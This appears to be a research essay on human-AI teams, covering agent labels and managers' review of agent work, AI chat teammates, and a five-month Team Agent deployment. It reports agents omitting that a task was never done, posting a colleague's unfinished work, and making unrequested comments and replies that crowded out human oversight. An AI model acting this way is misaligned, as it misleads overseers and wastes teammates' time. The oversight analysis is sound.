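A test could give people the same agent in three versions: without a cursor, with a cursor that follows its steps, and with a fake cursor that shows it reading files it never opened. The agent's work would contain a mistake it could have avoided by reading one of those files. If only the accurate cursor helped people find the mistake, the benefit would come from seeing which files the agent had opened. If people missed the mistake more often with the fake cursor, that cursor would be giving them false reassurance.

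Even an accurate cursor helps only while somebody is watching it. On Tuesday, only Hannah was at work to see that the cursor never went near the export.

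## Experiments on teams whose AI member communicates only by text

Many workplace agents have no cursor or avatar, so their teammates see only messages and edits. Researchers put such software into human teams before today's language models existed. Their experiments mostly measured how people communicated, divided the work and performed, not how many of the AI's mistakes they caught.

### A software pilot in a team of three

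In a series of experiments in Arizona, teams of three flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. Each member had a different job:

- The navigator planned the route and passed on the speed and altitude limits for each target.
- The pilot controlled the drone's heading, altitude and speed.
- The photographer set the camera, agreed an altitude and speed with the pilot, and reported whether the picture was good.

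Team members had to get information to the teammate who needed it before the drone reached the target, so the task soon showed which teams communicated too late.

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, compared ten drone teams that had a software pilot, ten that had an inexperienced human pilot, and ten that had an experimenter as pilot. All the teams communicated by text chat. The experimenter followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. The US Air Force Research Laboratory had built the software pilot on a computer model of human memory and reasoning, with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It still couldn't handle all the ways people phrase things, so participants got a template for writing to it.

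*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports scores for teams that started each of five 40-minute missions with 1,000 points and lost points for problems such as alarms and missed targets.

| Pilot | Average team score | Trend over the missions |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 293 | Fell |
| Inexperienced person | 249 | No significant change |
| Experimenter with a script | 398 | Rose |

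Teams with the software pilot did about as well as teams with a novice, and the 44-point gap between them could be due to chance (p = 0.178). But the teams with the software pilot processed individual targets less efficiently. In four missions the software stopped interacting with its teammates altogether, and Cooke and colleagues had to estimate the scores for those missions statistically.

Cooke and colleagues also recorded whether team members offered information before anyone asked ("pushing") or asked for it ("pulling"). In an earlier experiment with only human pilots, members volunteered their own status more often as they gained practice and asked about each other's status less, from 12.5 questions in the first mission to 8.3 in the fifth. Teams with the software pilot pulled more than they pushed.

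That result describes whole teams, so it doesn't prove that the software was the member holding back information, though the software is the most likely one. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a research review, attributes these teams' weaker coordination to agents' lack of anticipation, especially when something unexpected happens. The experimenter's high scores suggest that well-timed information is valuable, but the experimenter was also a trained pilot and flew better than the novices.

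*Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021), a later study with the same kind of task, had a hidden person play the AI. When conditions got worse, people volunteered more information to each other and trusted each other more, but voluntary information sharing and trust both fell between people and the supposed AI. Poor language software can't explain this, because the study used none, although the hidden person may have been imitating such software's limits.

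Today's agents don't need a template, but they can still leave out information a teammate needs. On Tuesday, the invoicing team's agent said it had filed a report but didn't mention that it had never run an export, which Farah had to find out herself.

### Writing adverts with a person or an agent

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) ran a much larger experiment with an agent that could edit the shared work. They analysed 2,234 people in the United States who had been randomly paired with another person (976) or an agent (1,258). Each team had 40 minutes to write adverts for a think tank's annual report, and people who submitted many good ones had a chance of winning $100. Nobody was told until afterwards whether their partner was human.

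The screen showed the advert on one side and a chat on the other. The advert consisted of a headline, two pieces of text and an image, which partners could choose from seven stock pictures or generate. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received the chat history, the advert's current text and a screenshot of the image. Every ten seconds the system prompted it to act or wait. It could do everything a human partner could except submit an advert.

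A separate group of 1,168 people rated the adverts.

| Measure | With an agent, compared with a human partner |
|---|---|
| Messages each person sent | 56% more |
| Share of messages about the task | 24% higher |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |
| Share of the text that the partner wrote | 58% instead of 50% |
| Adverts submitted per person | 50% more |
| Rating of the text (1–7) | 0.32 points higher |
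| Rating of the image (1–7) | 0.14 points lower |
| Variety of wording among adverts | Lower |

(The United Nations University and others have repeated a figure of 137% more messages, which comes from an earlier version of the paper.)

A language model sorted the messages into types. People sent a larger share of suggestions and instructions, such as a request for a picture of someone at a desk, when their partner was an agent. Social and emotional messages, such as "Sorry for the delay! Had to grab coffee", made up a 23% larger share of messages in human pairs.

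People paired with an agent therefore worked more like supervisors, telling their partner what to write and typing less themselves. Ju and Aral call this delegation, but they measured only who produced the text. An agent that pastes in whole paragraphs will raise its share of the text whether or not anyone asked it to. When people praised the agent's work, its share was 6.6 percentage points higher in the minutes around the praise, which is better evidence that they chose to delegate. Praise between two people had no significant link to the praised person's share. Handing over more work after a few good results is reasonable for adverts, which anyone can judge at a glance, but riskier for bug reports.

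The 50% gain in adverts is per person, and a pair of people still submitted more adverts in total than one person with an agent. The human pairs may also have lost time waiting for each other, because both members had to confirm each advert, whereas a person with an agent could submit one alone.

Ju and Aral had nobody work alone, so they can't separate the benefit of having a partner from the cost of coordinating with one. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, did include people working alone, and those who used AI performed as well as teams without it. This suggests that much of what an agent adds to a small team may be ordinary help with the work.

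In early 2025, Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the adverts on the social network X, where they appeared about 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. Adverts made with agents did not differ significantly from the others in click rate, cost per click or how long viewers spent on the report. Each extra point on the text rating was associated with about 3.5% more clicks, but agents had raised that rating by only a third of a point, which corresponds to about 1% more clicks.

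Among people working with an agent, those who wrote more about the task made higher-rated adverts. Human pairs who sent more social messages made more adverts. The paper's abstract presents communication style as the cause, but Ju and Aral did not assign participants a style and later concede that this part of the analysis is correlational. *Let's Think Together!* provides some support. It studied teams of three in an emergency-response simulation and found that messages about actions and explicitly shared goals particularly helped teams with AI members. People in those teams also trusted the AI members less.

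### Who recognised an AI partner

After the task, 94.5% of people paired with an agent correctly identified their partner as an AI, but only 57.4% of people paired with a human correctly identified their partner as human. It seems that agents were easy to recognise in a chat, and that human strangers could easily be mistaken for agents.

The scoring exaggerates this contrast. Participants rated their belief that their partner was an AI from 1 to 7, and Ju and Aral counted a 4, the middle of the scale, as believing it. Participants who chose 4 because they had no idea were therefore scored as correct only when their partner was an AI.

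Ju and Aral's regression estimates can be rearranged to compare people by whether their partner was a human or an AI and by which they believed it was. The differences are relative to people who correctly believed their partner was human.

| Partner | Belief | Messages sent | Share of messages about the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | AI, or unsure | 5 fewer | 2 points higher |
| Agent | Person | 2 fewer | 5 points higher |
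| Agent | AI, or unsure | 14 more | 11 points higher |

People became much more businesslike only when their partner was an AI agent and they believed it was one. Those who suspected a human partner of being an AI hardly cut their small talk, so the belief alone was not enough to cause the change.

This is suggestive at best. Fewer than 70 people thought the agent was a person, so the middle row is imprecise. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who sends an agent many requests has more chances to notice that it answers like software.

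### How people talk to each other

In a larger team, an agent may also affect how the people talk to each other. Nia Nixon and colleagues tested this in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026). For 18 minutes, 16 teams of two students and an AI and 17 teams of three students discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. Everyone used text chat under a random nickname. The AI was a small Google model with a fixed persona called "Clever Lamarr".

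In teams of students and an AI, the AI wrote the most but contributed the least new information. Students in these teams responded to each other less than students in all-human teams did, and they reported less belonging and lower status. They felt less valued the more the AI dominated the chat.

In *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, the consultant Graffius (2026) points out that teams with an AI had two people and the others had three, and that smaller groups of people interact differently even without an AI. Nixon and colleagues used per-student measures to reduce this problem, but these can't remove it. They also didn't vary how much the AI talked. A person who posted constantly and added little might have had the same effect, so Graffius sees the result as evidence about talkative, uninformative AI members, not AI members in general.

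*Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) found a similar imbalance. Teams of two people and an AI took turns about as evenly as teams of three people, but their word counts were significantly more uneven. The paper cites earlier work in which AI members wrote nearly four times as many words as human members. The AI often endorsed what people said, but people rarely endorsed what the AI said and directly acknowledged only each other.

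People on these teams respond to each other less, which is worrying for an overseer. On Tuesday, Dmitri could have corrected the agent's mistake with one line to Hannah, but the agent had already answered her.

An AI can also influence what people say after they stop using it. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, had 97 people answer customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to be either warm or formal. Each participant then spent about five minutes describing the work face to face to an experimenter who didn't know which version the participant had used.

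Some overlap with ChatGPT's words was inevitable, because everyone was discussing the same complaints. Riedl and colleagues therefore compared each person's speech with the words ChatGPT had shown them and with the words it had shown someone in the other group. On average, an utterance shared 3.00 words with the text the speaker had seen and 2.79 with the other text. The effect is real but small, at about one extra shared word in every five utterances.

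Another experiment by the same researchers used a recorded voice, so its results may not carry over to text. Twenty teams of three or four people solved a puzzle on a video call while a "Puzzle Master" gave scripted hints at fixed times. Half the teams got useful hints, and the rest got misleading or irrelevant ones. Teams talked more about whatever the voice had just mentioned. Teams that got bad hints didn't adopt the voice's names for the central parts of the puzzle, but they did adopt its names for minor things. Most participants didn't consider the voice a member of the team, so an AI may not need to be trusted or accepted to steer a conversation.

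Riedl and colleagues acknowledge that a printed instruction sheet would probably have a similar influence. However, someone can check a sheet before handing it out. The invoicing team's list of known issues worked much like an instruction sheet, but nobody had checked the agent's entry before Owen repeated it to a customer.

The researchers also counted pronouns as a sign of group feeling. Teams that got bad hints in a robotic voice seemed to unite against the voice, while teams that got the same hints in a human voice used "we" much less. Each condition had only five teams, so the experiment needs repeating.

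### Missing presence, speed, skill or text

An AI member that communicates only by text could change a team because it lacks social presence, writes faster than people do, or is better or worse at the job. Text may also be a poor medium for the work, whether a person or an AI is writing.

The AI's lack of a face and body cannot explain the main differences in these text experiments, because participants could not see their human partners either. Ju and Aral's participants saw their human partners only through messages and edits, and the teammates in Nixon's experiment communicated only by chat. Social presence could still matter in a broader sense if people write differently to someone who might be bored, offended or grateful, but the experiments did not separate that effect from the effects of the agent's speed, skill and style.

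The Arizona experiments come closest to separating the causes, because Cooke and colleagues changed some of them one at a time.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text as a medium | All-human teams using text or voice | No significant difference in score |
| Belief that a member is software | Human pilots described to their teammates as software or as people | Almost identical scores (256 and 259) |
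| Skill | Trained or inexperienced human pilots | 149 points higher with a trained pilot |
| Speed and number of messages | None | Unknown |
| Missing face or body | None | Unknown |

The comparison of text and voice involved only ten teams of each kind, but the voice teams scored higher in every mission. Text messages went unread for an average of 10.5 seconds, and teams with shorter delays did better. An agent that reads messages instantly removes the delay at its own end, but its human teammates still have to notice its replies.

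The experiment was a weak test of how believing the pilot was software affects teammates, because most of those told this probably didn't believe it. Of this group, 90% later said they had suspected the pilot was a person, although the question encouraged that answer. They still rated the pilot as a better team member than did teammates who expected a human. They also sent more suggestions (696 against 511 across all teams), which Cooke and colleagues interpret as a wish to control automation, but the difference was not significant overall.

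A more skilled AI doesn't always make a better team. In an experiment described in the interview *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024), AI players were individually better than their human teammates, yet their teams did worse. Surveys suggested that teams became less sociable, which reduced people's motivation, effort and trust. The harm also spread to all-human teams playing alongside them, which did worse in the first round after the AI players joined.

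Work can still feel social when people do it with software. In an earlier version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*, people who used AI reported more positive emotions. *The New Social Image* (2026) varied an AI member's competence and how often it took the initiative. People tended to see it as a boss when it was competent and often took the initiative, and as a subordinate still learning the job when it often took the initiative but wasn't competent. Its social role therefore depended partly on what it did, even though it had no face.

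Ju and Aral propose telling some participants that their partner is an AI and leaving others to guess, and separately varying how capable the agent is. Slowing the agent to a person's typing speed and limiting it to as many messages as a person sends would test the two other explanations that can be tested without new technology. Adding a face to the same agent would then show how much the lack of one matters.

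Such experiments should also last longer. *Out of sync* (2026) followed student teams for five weeks, some with a supportive agent and others with one that focused on the thinking the task required. Teams with the supportive agent had lower collaboration ratings at first but later overtook the others, so a single session would have favoured the agent whose teams ended up with lower ratings. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, add that most experiments bring together strangers for one short task. Strangers have not developed a habit of correcting each other that an agent could interrupt, whereas Dmitri had worked with Hannah long enough to know what she meant by "again".

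## Experiments on calling an agent a tool, an employee or a teammate

Some companies call their agents tools, while others give them a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. Teams in one five-month deployment argued over whether "teammate" was the right word. In an experiment with 813 managers, these labels made no significant difference on average to how well people checked the work. The result that newspapers reported applies to fewer than a quarter of those managers.

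### The survey and the experiment

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance. 31% of them said their company's leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said the company lists AI agents on its organisation chart or on a chart of who does what. Wiles and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary accounts agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It can schedule an invoice for payment, but a manager has to approve the payment.

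The managers came from a commercial network of experts, so the 23% may not hold for companies in general. Managers who reported agents on the chart worked for larger companies and used AI more often. Three quarters of them said their company also presents AI as a tool.

About a week later, in January 2026, the managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers got budgets and HR managers got job descriptions. State of Brand's *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026) gives the examples of a budget that projected savings while its spreadsheet showed rising costs, and an entry-level job that required more than ten years' experience. A total of 813 managers took part and passed an attention check.

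Everyone in the same field saw the same documents, but Wiles and colleagues randomly gave each manager one of three accounts of who had drafted them:

- **AI tool:** the manager had drafted them with an AI tool and had only recently started using it.
- **AI employee:** ALEX-3, an AI system, had drafted them. It had joined the manager's team six months earlier as a direct report and was on the department's organisation chart.
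- **Human employee:** Alex, a person, had drafted them. Alex had also joined six months earlier as a direct report and was on the chart.

The first two accounts differ in name, job, history and authorship, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the word "employee". A manager has good reason to check a new tool, and might reasonably relax about an assistant who has lasted six months. The first account also makes the manager the author of the drafts.

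### What changed, and for whom

Wiles and colleagues scored each review with a measure called F1, which combines recall (the share of the errors that a manager caught) with precision (the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of which are errors. Recall is 7/20 = 0.35, precision is 7/10 = 0.70, and F1 is 0.47. The managers' scores were close to these.

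Managers also said whether they wanted someone else to review the documents again. Nearly everyone said yes when no tickets were at stake. Wiles and colleagues then repeated the question, but now a manager who asked for a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Asking therefore made sense only for managers who thought they had probably missed most of the errors. Finally, each manager divided 100% of the accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the company's leadership and others.

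In the table, the figures for the AI employee are the tool group's averages plus the estimated effect of the label.

| Average | All managers: AI tool | All managers: AI employee | Agents on the chart: AI tool | Agents on the chart: AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Errors caught | 41% | 41% | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for a review with tickets at stake | 46% | 48% | 50% | 72% |
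| Accountability assigned to themselves | 59% | 58% | 51% | 42% |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 14% | 17% | 19% | 27% |

Across all managers, none of the differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. Among managers whose companies list agents on a chart, the AI-employee label lowered F1 by 16%, raised requests for review by 44% and moved about 9 percentage points of accountability away from the manager.

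Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, called the extra requests "passing the buck" in an interview for *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026). The tickets suggest a kinder interpretation. In the same group, the AI-employee label made managers' decisions to ask for a review match their actual performance more often. This is partly because people who catch fewer errors are more often right to ask for help. Still, a manager who has checked badly does less harm by asking for a second opinion than by signing off. Whether the second review would make up for the first depends on how carefully the next person reads, and the experiment did not include a second reviewer.

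### Why some accounts say 18%

BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article by several of the researchers, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors. The 16% in the research paper is the drop in F1, which also depends on false alarms. The share of errors caught fell from 37% to 30%, a drop of about 19%. The 18% therefore most likely refers to errors caught, from a slightly different version of the analysis. It doesn't seem to be a later correction, because HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* still gives 16% in its account of the paper's July 2026 version.

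Several accounts leave out the subgroup, which matters much more than confusing 16% with 18%. BCG attributes the 18% to a study of more than 1,200 managers, although it comes from about 60 managers for each label. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues also leave the subgroup out of their own public summary, where they write that humanising AI can reduce the quality of review.

Two other claims in the press don't match the March draft. In the draft, F1 averaged 0.48 across all managers for both the human employee and the AI tool, but Krass writes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that managers were most careful with work by a human. The labels in the experiment had no significant effect on how much managers worried about their jobs, but Rogelberg reports that those given the AI employee worried more. In the draft's survey, this worry was correlated with having leaders who call AI a teammate.

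### The accountability wedge

Wiles and colleagues explain their results with an "accountability wedge", a gap between whoever people feel is responsible and whoever an organisation can actually hold responsible. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool feels like its author, so signing it means vouching for their own work.
2. A manager who receives the same budget from an employee feels like a supervisor, and thinks of any mistake as the employee's.
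3. If the employee is a person, the company can retrain, reassign or dismiss them, so they really can bear some of the responsibility.
4. If the employee is an AI, none of this is possible. The manager feels less responsible, but nobody else has become more so.

Emma Wiles told HCAMag that someone who started calling their spreadsheet Steve might come to believe that Steve had made the mistake. Krass quotes a manager whose company has an agent called Kevin. When there are errors, the manager's colleagues ask why Kevin made them.

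Wiles and colleagues also borrow from economics the distinction between formal authority, which is the right to approve something, and real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. A manager who signs whatever ALEX-3 drafts keeps formal authority but gives up real authority.

The answers about accountability fit the argument, but they don't show that feeling less responsible makes people check less. Managers divided up the accountability after reviewing the documents, so those who knew they had skimmed may have preferred to assign less of it to themselves. The draft also reports that in companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, the AI-employee label moved between 5 and 6 points of accountability from the manager to the AI but hardly changed F1 or requests for review. People can apparently hold an AI partly responsible and still check its work as well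 as before.

### How much weight the subgroup can bear

Researchers who find no overall effect can nearly always find one in a subgroup if they divide the sample in enough ways. This subgroup effect is more credible because managers reported whether their company had agents on a chart before they saw any label, so the label can't have influenced their answer. The effect is also plausible, since "AI employee" may mean little to someone who has never encountered one. Wiles and colleagues also divided the sample by daily AI use, industry and company size, and none of these divisions produced the same pattern.

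The estimates are imprecise, however. The label's effect on F1 differed by 0.084 between managers with and without agents on the chart, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be negligible or twice the estimate. The difference was 25 percentage points for requests for review (interval 8 to 42) and 10 points for the accountability that managers assigned to themselves, where the interval just includes zero. The evidence is therefore strongest for the requests and weakest for the shift in accountability, which is what the theory is about.

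The March draft divides the sample this way and tests for differences on 24 outcomes. Four differences were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one. But three of the four are calculated using the share of errors caught, so the four results amount to only two findings, that managers caught fewer errors and that they asked for more reviews.

In *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, Bedard (2026) registered the experiment in a public registry just before it began. The entry lists the main outcomes and the three characteristics balanced across the groups, but it doesn't mention organisation charts. The detailed analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers chose this subgroup before or after seeing the data.

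As a further check, Wiles and colleagues make a comparison with the human employee, and they conclude from it that managers treat an AI employee differently from a human one. This comparison adds no new evidence, because it uses the same equation with a different group as the baseline, and its key estimates are identical to the original ones.

Companies also weren't randomly assigned to put agents on their charts, so even if the effect is real, the chart may not cause it. Managers at companies that list agents may already be used to receiving work from them and have learned how little checking they can do without causing problems. The result justifies precautions that take little effort and another experiment that recruits only managers from such companies, but not telling a company that giving its agent a job title will cause a 16% loss on any measure.

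### When people blame themselves

Another set of experiments seems to point the other way. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people to imagine a two-member team that processes bank loan applications. One member was always a person, and the other was either an AI system or a second person. In the scenario, an internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake but did not identify which member had caused it.

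Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the partner's) to 100 (all the person's). Some imagined themselves as the person on the team, and others judged somebody else in that role.

| Imagined mistake | Person being judged | Partner is an AI | Partner is a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (study 1) | Participant | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified client finances (study 2) | Someone else | 65 | 51 |
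| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| Loans that clients could not afford (study 3) | Participant | 59 | 48 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Someone else | 64 | 55 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Participant | 56 | 45 |

In every case, people held the person more responsible when the partner was an AI. This was true even when they were judging themselves, and whether the mistake was serious or only made another team work overtime. All the differences were statistically significant, although the first was small.

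Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is perceived autonomy, meaning how free someone seems to choose what to do. In the second study, participants rated the person as much more autonomous than an AI partner but only slightly more autonomous than a human one. In a statistical model, perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 of the 12 extra points of responsibility. The results did not support two other explanations. People with an AI partner did not feel a greater threat to their own worth. They thought an AI had less of a mind than a person, but this didn't predict how they divided the responsibility.

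Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister these experiments, all the scenarios concerned bank loans, and no participant worked with an AI or risked a job by accepting blame. The scale also let participants divide responsibility only between the person and the AI, so they could not blame the bank for buying a poor system or the company that built it. Participants who thought it absurd to blame software could only move the slider towards the person.

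### How both results can be true

Wiles and colleagues mainly compare two descriptions of an AI, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compare an AI with a person. People could easily assign the most responsibility to themselves when they use an AI tool, less when they supervise an AI employee, and even less when they work with another person. The first experiment also included a human employee, so its figures allow a rough test of this ordering. The table shows how much accountability managers assigned to themselves, again calculated from the tool group's averages and the estimated effects.

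| Who drafted the documents | No agents on the company's chart | Agents on the company's chart |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 62% | 51% |
| AI employee | 62% | 42% |
| Human employee | 56% | 57% |

Managers whose companies had no agents on the organization chart kept more of the accountability when the employee was an AI than when it was a person, as Nyilasy and colleagues would expect. That gap could be due to chance, since another estimate in the draft puts it at about 4 points, which is not significant. Managers whose companies had agents on the chart kept less of the accountability for an AI employee than for a human one. The results of the two sets of experiments therefore conflict only for people whose companies already treat agents as staff, and Nyilasy and colleagues didn't ask participants about their employers.

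Perceived autonomy could explain this too. An AI described simply as "a system" seems to do what it is told, so responsibility falls on the person working with it. An AI with a title, a role and a place on the org chart may seem to make its own decisions. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect they found might reverse if people were told that an AI had broad authority. To test this, researchers could vary the agent's title and its actual permissions separately. If perceived autonomy is the cause, a grand title should have little effect on people who know that the agent can't do anything without approval.

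The tasks also differed in timing. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants already knew that something had gone wrong, whereas the managers were still looking for errors and had only their own opinion of how well they had done. A person can feel little responsibility while skimming a report and a great deal once it has caused trouble, when it is too late for that feeling to help catch the mistake. Hannah felt no need to open the agent's bug report on Tuesday, but by Wednesday morning she may well have felt that she should have.

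### Labels on a partner who talks back

ALEX-3 never spoke to anyone, and the managers only read a description and some documents. This kept the work the same but left out everything an agent does in a chat. When an agent communicates, people react to both the label and the messages, and the two effects are hard to separate.

A Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the AI, can remove differences in skill. It removes differences in communication only if the hidden person writes the same amount, just as promptly and in the same manner, under both labels. In the drone study by Bhatti and colleagues, for example, the hidden person may have been imitating older software. If such a partner also says less, a poor result could come from the reduced communication rather than the label.

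Researchers could have the hidden person follow the same script under both labels, then compare the results with those from a script with half as many messages. If teams did worse only with the shorter script, a company should focus on what its agent reports rather than its label.

### Names, titles and owners

Nobody has tested the effect of a name by itself. ALEX-3 had a name, a job, a manager and six months on the team, so the results are no particular reason for a company to rename an agent that has a human name such as Kevin. Kropp told Rogelberg that he advises companies to be aware of how names and organisation charts change people's behaviour and to manage the effects, but that he isn't telling them to avoid either.

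Calling an agent an employee didn't make managers in the experiment any keener to adopt AI, though one reason to use the label is that it might help people accept the agent. But about 89% of the tool group wanted to adopt AI without that label, which left little room for an increase. The label could still help or hurt acceptance among people who distrust AI.

*Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends treating agents more like staff, with defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation. This conflicts with Wiles and colleagues less than it appears to, because a company can write down what an agent may do, who answers for it and how well it performs without calling it an employee. Ruth's new rule for the invoicing team's agent is equally useful whether the agent is called a "bug tool" or a "support analyst".

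Wiles told HCAMag that every agent should have a person who owns it and answers for its mistakes. This is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it, and naming an owner may not be enough. Managers in the AI-employee group knew that ALEX-3 was their direct report, which in effect made them its named owner, yet those with agents on the chart still assigned themselves less accountability than managers with a tool did. Wiles and colleagues also recommend minimum standards for review, and requests for a second opinion that add to the first check instead of replacing it. Unlike naming an owner, standards like these specify what the owner should do.

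Ownership can also have side effects. Nyilasy and colleagues warn that people who work with an AI may take unfair blame for its faults. This is more likely if the owner can't see what the agent did or change how it works. The owner's coworkers may also stop checking the agent's work once somebody else is responsible. If Ruth became the agent's owner, Dmitri might scroll past everything it writes, as he did with the report assigned to Farah. An experiment on named owners should therefore count the errors that coworkers catch as well as those the owner catches.

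## A five-month deployment of one agent in more than 20 teams

Unlike the managers who reviewed ALEX-3's drafts, members of more than 20 teams at a large technology company worked alongside a real agent, for up to five months in 2026. Qadri and colleagues asked some of them about the experience.

Team Agent had its own account and took part in the teams' group chats, shared documents and bug tracking. Over the five months it handled more than 41,000 conversational turns. It answered questions, wrote and commented on documents, tagged people in bugs, reacted to messages with emoji and sent private messages. It had a memory, and some teams ran one copy with the same memory across several chats. Its developers wanted it to act unprompted as much as possible and to be friendly to everyone. They also had it coach people privately on how they treated their colleagues. Private messages were meant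 to be opt-in, with each team keeping a list of people the agent could contact.

### Whose accounts these are

The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026, for about 45 minutes each. Eleven of the interviewees were software engineers, and the others were program managers, research scientists and a product manager. The interviewers asked everyone to recall one occasion when the agent had helped the team and one when it had harmed it. This is a good way to collect detailed stories, but the number of bad episodes doesn't measure how often the agent went wrong, because everyone was asked for one.

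Nobody measured errors or time lost. The 41,000 turns show how much people used the agent, but the findings come from what people remembered. Only four of the 17 had used it for the full five months. Eight had used it for a month or less, four of them for a week, so some complaints may come from people who were still getting used to it. Slow changes, such as overseers losing skill or growing complacent, would hardly show up in a group like this.

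Everyone interviewed had used the agent, so the study leaves out teams that turned it down, though it includes people who disliked it. One felt that the company had "thrust" it upon them, and another had learned early on to ignore it. All the interviewees worked for one company whose staff already experiment with the newest AI, so an office like the invoicing team's might have coped worse or switched the agent off.

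Some of the study's authors developed Team Agent, so they had a reason to want favourable results. The three authors who conducted and analysed the interviews had no part in developing it. They told participants this, and said that the developers would not see raw data that could identify them. Some of the comments were harsh, which suggests that participants believed these assurances.

### A morning of false alarms

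Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current. When two versions of a document differed, it took the difference for a mistake and left comments saying that passages were outdated, wrong or inconsistent. The next morning, the developers found a large number of notifications and stopped their work to deal with them, which one participant said "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning".

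The versions did differ, but the agent didn't know that people revise documents and keep the old drafts. It made the same mistake in conversation, where it quoted speculative notes as though the team had agreed on them. It also turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody had asked for or opened.

Everyone who gets a notification has to read the comment behind it. If the agent leaves 20 comments and eight developers each spend a minute on every comment, they spend a total of 160 minutes reading before anyone fixes anything. Fan-out estimates don't include this time.

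False alarms also lead people to stop reading the agent's messages. The same agent found a real bug in a way that one participant thought no person would have tried. A colleague who had already learned to ignore the agent would probably have missed its message about the bug.

In another team, the agent tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. Qadri and colleagues attribute this to the agent confusing a position in the organisation with involvement in the work. People are normally tagged when they need to act, so each misdirected tag makes the next one a little easier to overlook. The invoicing team's agent made a similar but more understandable mistake when it assigned a fault to Farah because she was the last person to change the code.

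### The poster and the private chat

One participant had an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the participant said it looked good and they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted the link.

The poster was in the team's own folder, so this was hardly a leak in the technical sense. The participant was relying on an unwritten rule that people don't show a colleague's work before the colleague is ready. Permission settings rarely record whether a file's author wants anyone to look at it yet.

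The developers had tried to prevent one kind of disclosure by separating the agent's private conversations from its knowledge of the group chat. This worked as intended, but it meant that people couldn't tell the agent something in confidence and have it take that into account in the group, as a good program manager would. Another participant doubted that any fixed rule could get this right, since even engineers sometimes misjudge what to share widely.

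Teams that used one memory across several chats had the opposite worry, that the agent would share information in the wrong chat. One participant didn't want what the agent learned in a chat of 20 people to turn up in one with 1,500. Another wanted it to know what the team's leads had discussed but be discreet about it elsewhere. People didn't trust it to do that, so they discussed hiring where the agent couldn't read it.

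### What "Sure" meant

One participant described telling the agent to stop responding so much. It answered "Sure", and the participant had no idea whether its memory had changed, or where.

When an agent answers "Sure" to a request to change its behavior, it may have stored a new rule, it may comply only until the conversation ends, or it may just have produced a likely reply. An overseer can't tell which from the reply alone. The same answer from a colleague is decent evidence that the request got through, because a person who agrees and then carries on as before will have to explain why. An overseer could tell what the agent had done if it posted the rule it had saved, such as "In this channel I now reply only when someone tags me", with a link for editing it. Someone would still have to check a few days later that the agent was following the rule.

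Without such evidence, people have little reason to keep correcting an agent. The designers who shared a canvas with an agent stopped stepping in once it had undone their changes. One participant who worked with Team Agent felt they had to watch everything it did, which is about as tiring as doing the work themselves.

### Replies that looked like help

Colleagues often use an emoji reaction to signal that they have seen a message or taken care of it. When Team Agent added reactions in the middle of conversations, people had to work out what the reactions meant. If the agent puts a thumbs-up under one of Hannah's messages, for example, her colleagues can't tell from it whether any person has read the message.

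The agent's replies caused more serious trouble. When one participant asked for help in a group chat, the agent would answer first, with a reply that didn't help. Colleagues saw a response, assumed that someone was handling the problem and said nothing. The participant called this a "bystander effect".

The term goes back to an experiment in Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. The other voices were recordings, and one of the recorded speakers then seemed to have a seizure. Before the voice cut off, 85% of the students who believed nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. Darley and Latané suggested that bystanders share the responsibility and the potential blame, and that each may assume somebody else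 is already acting.

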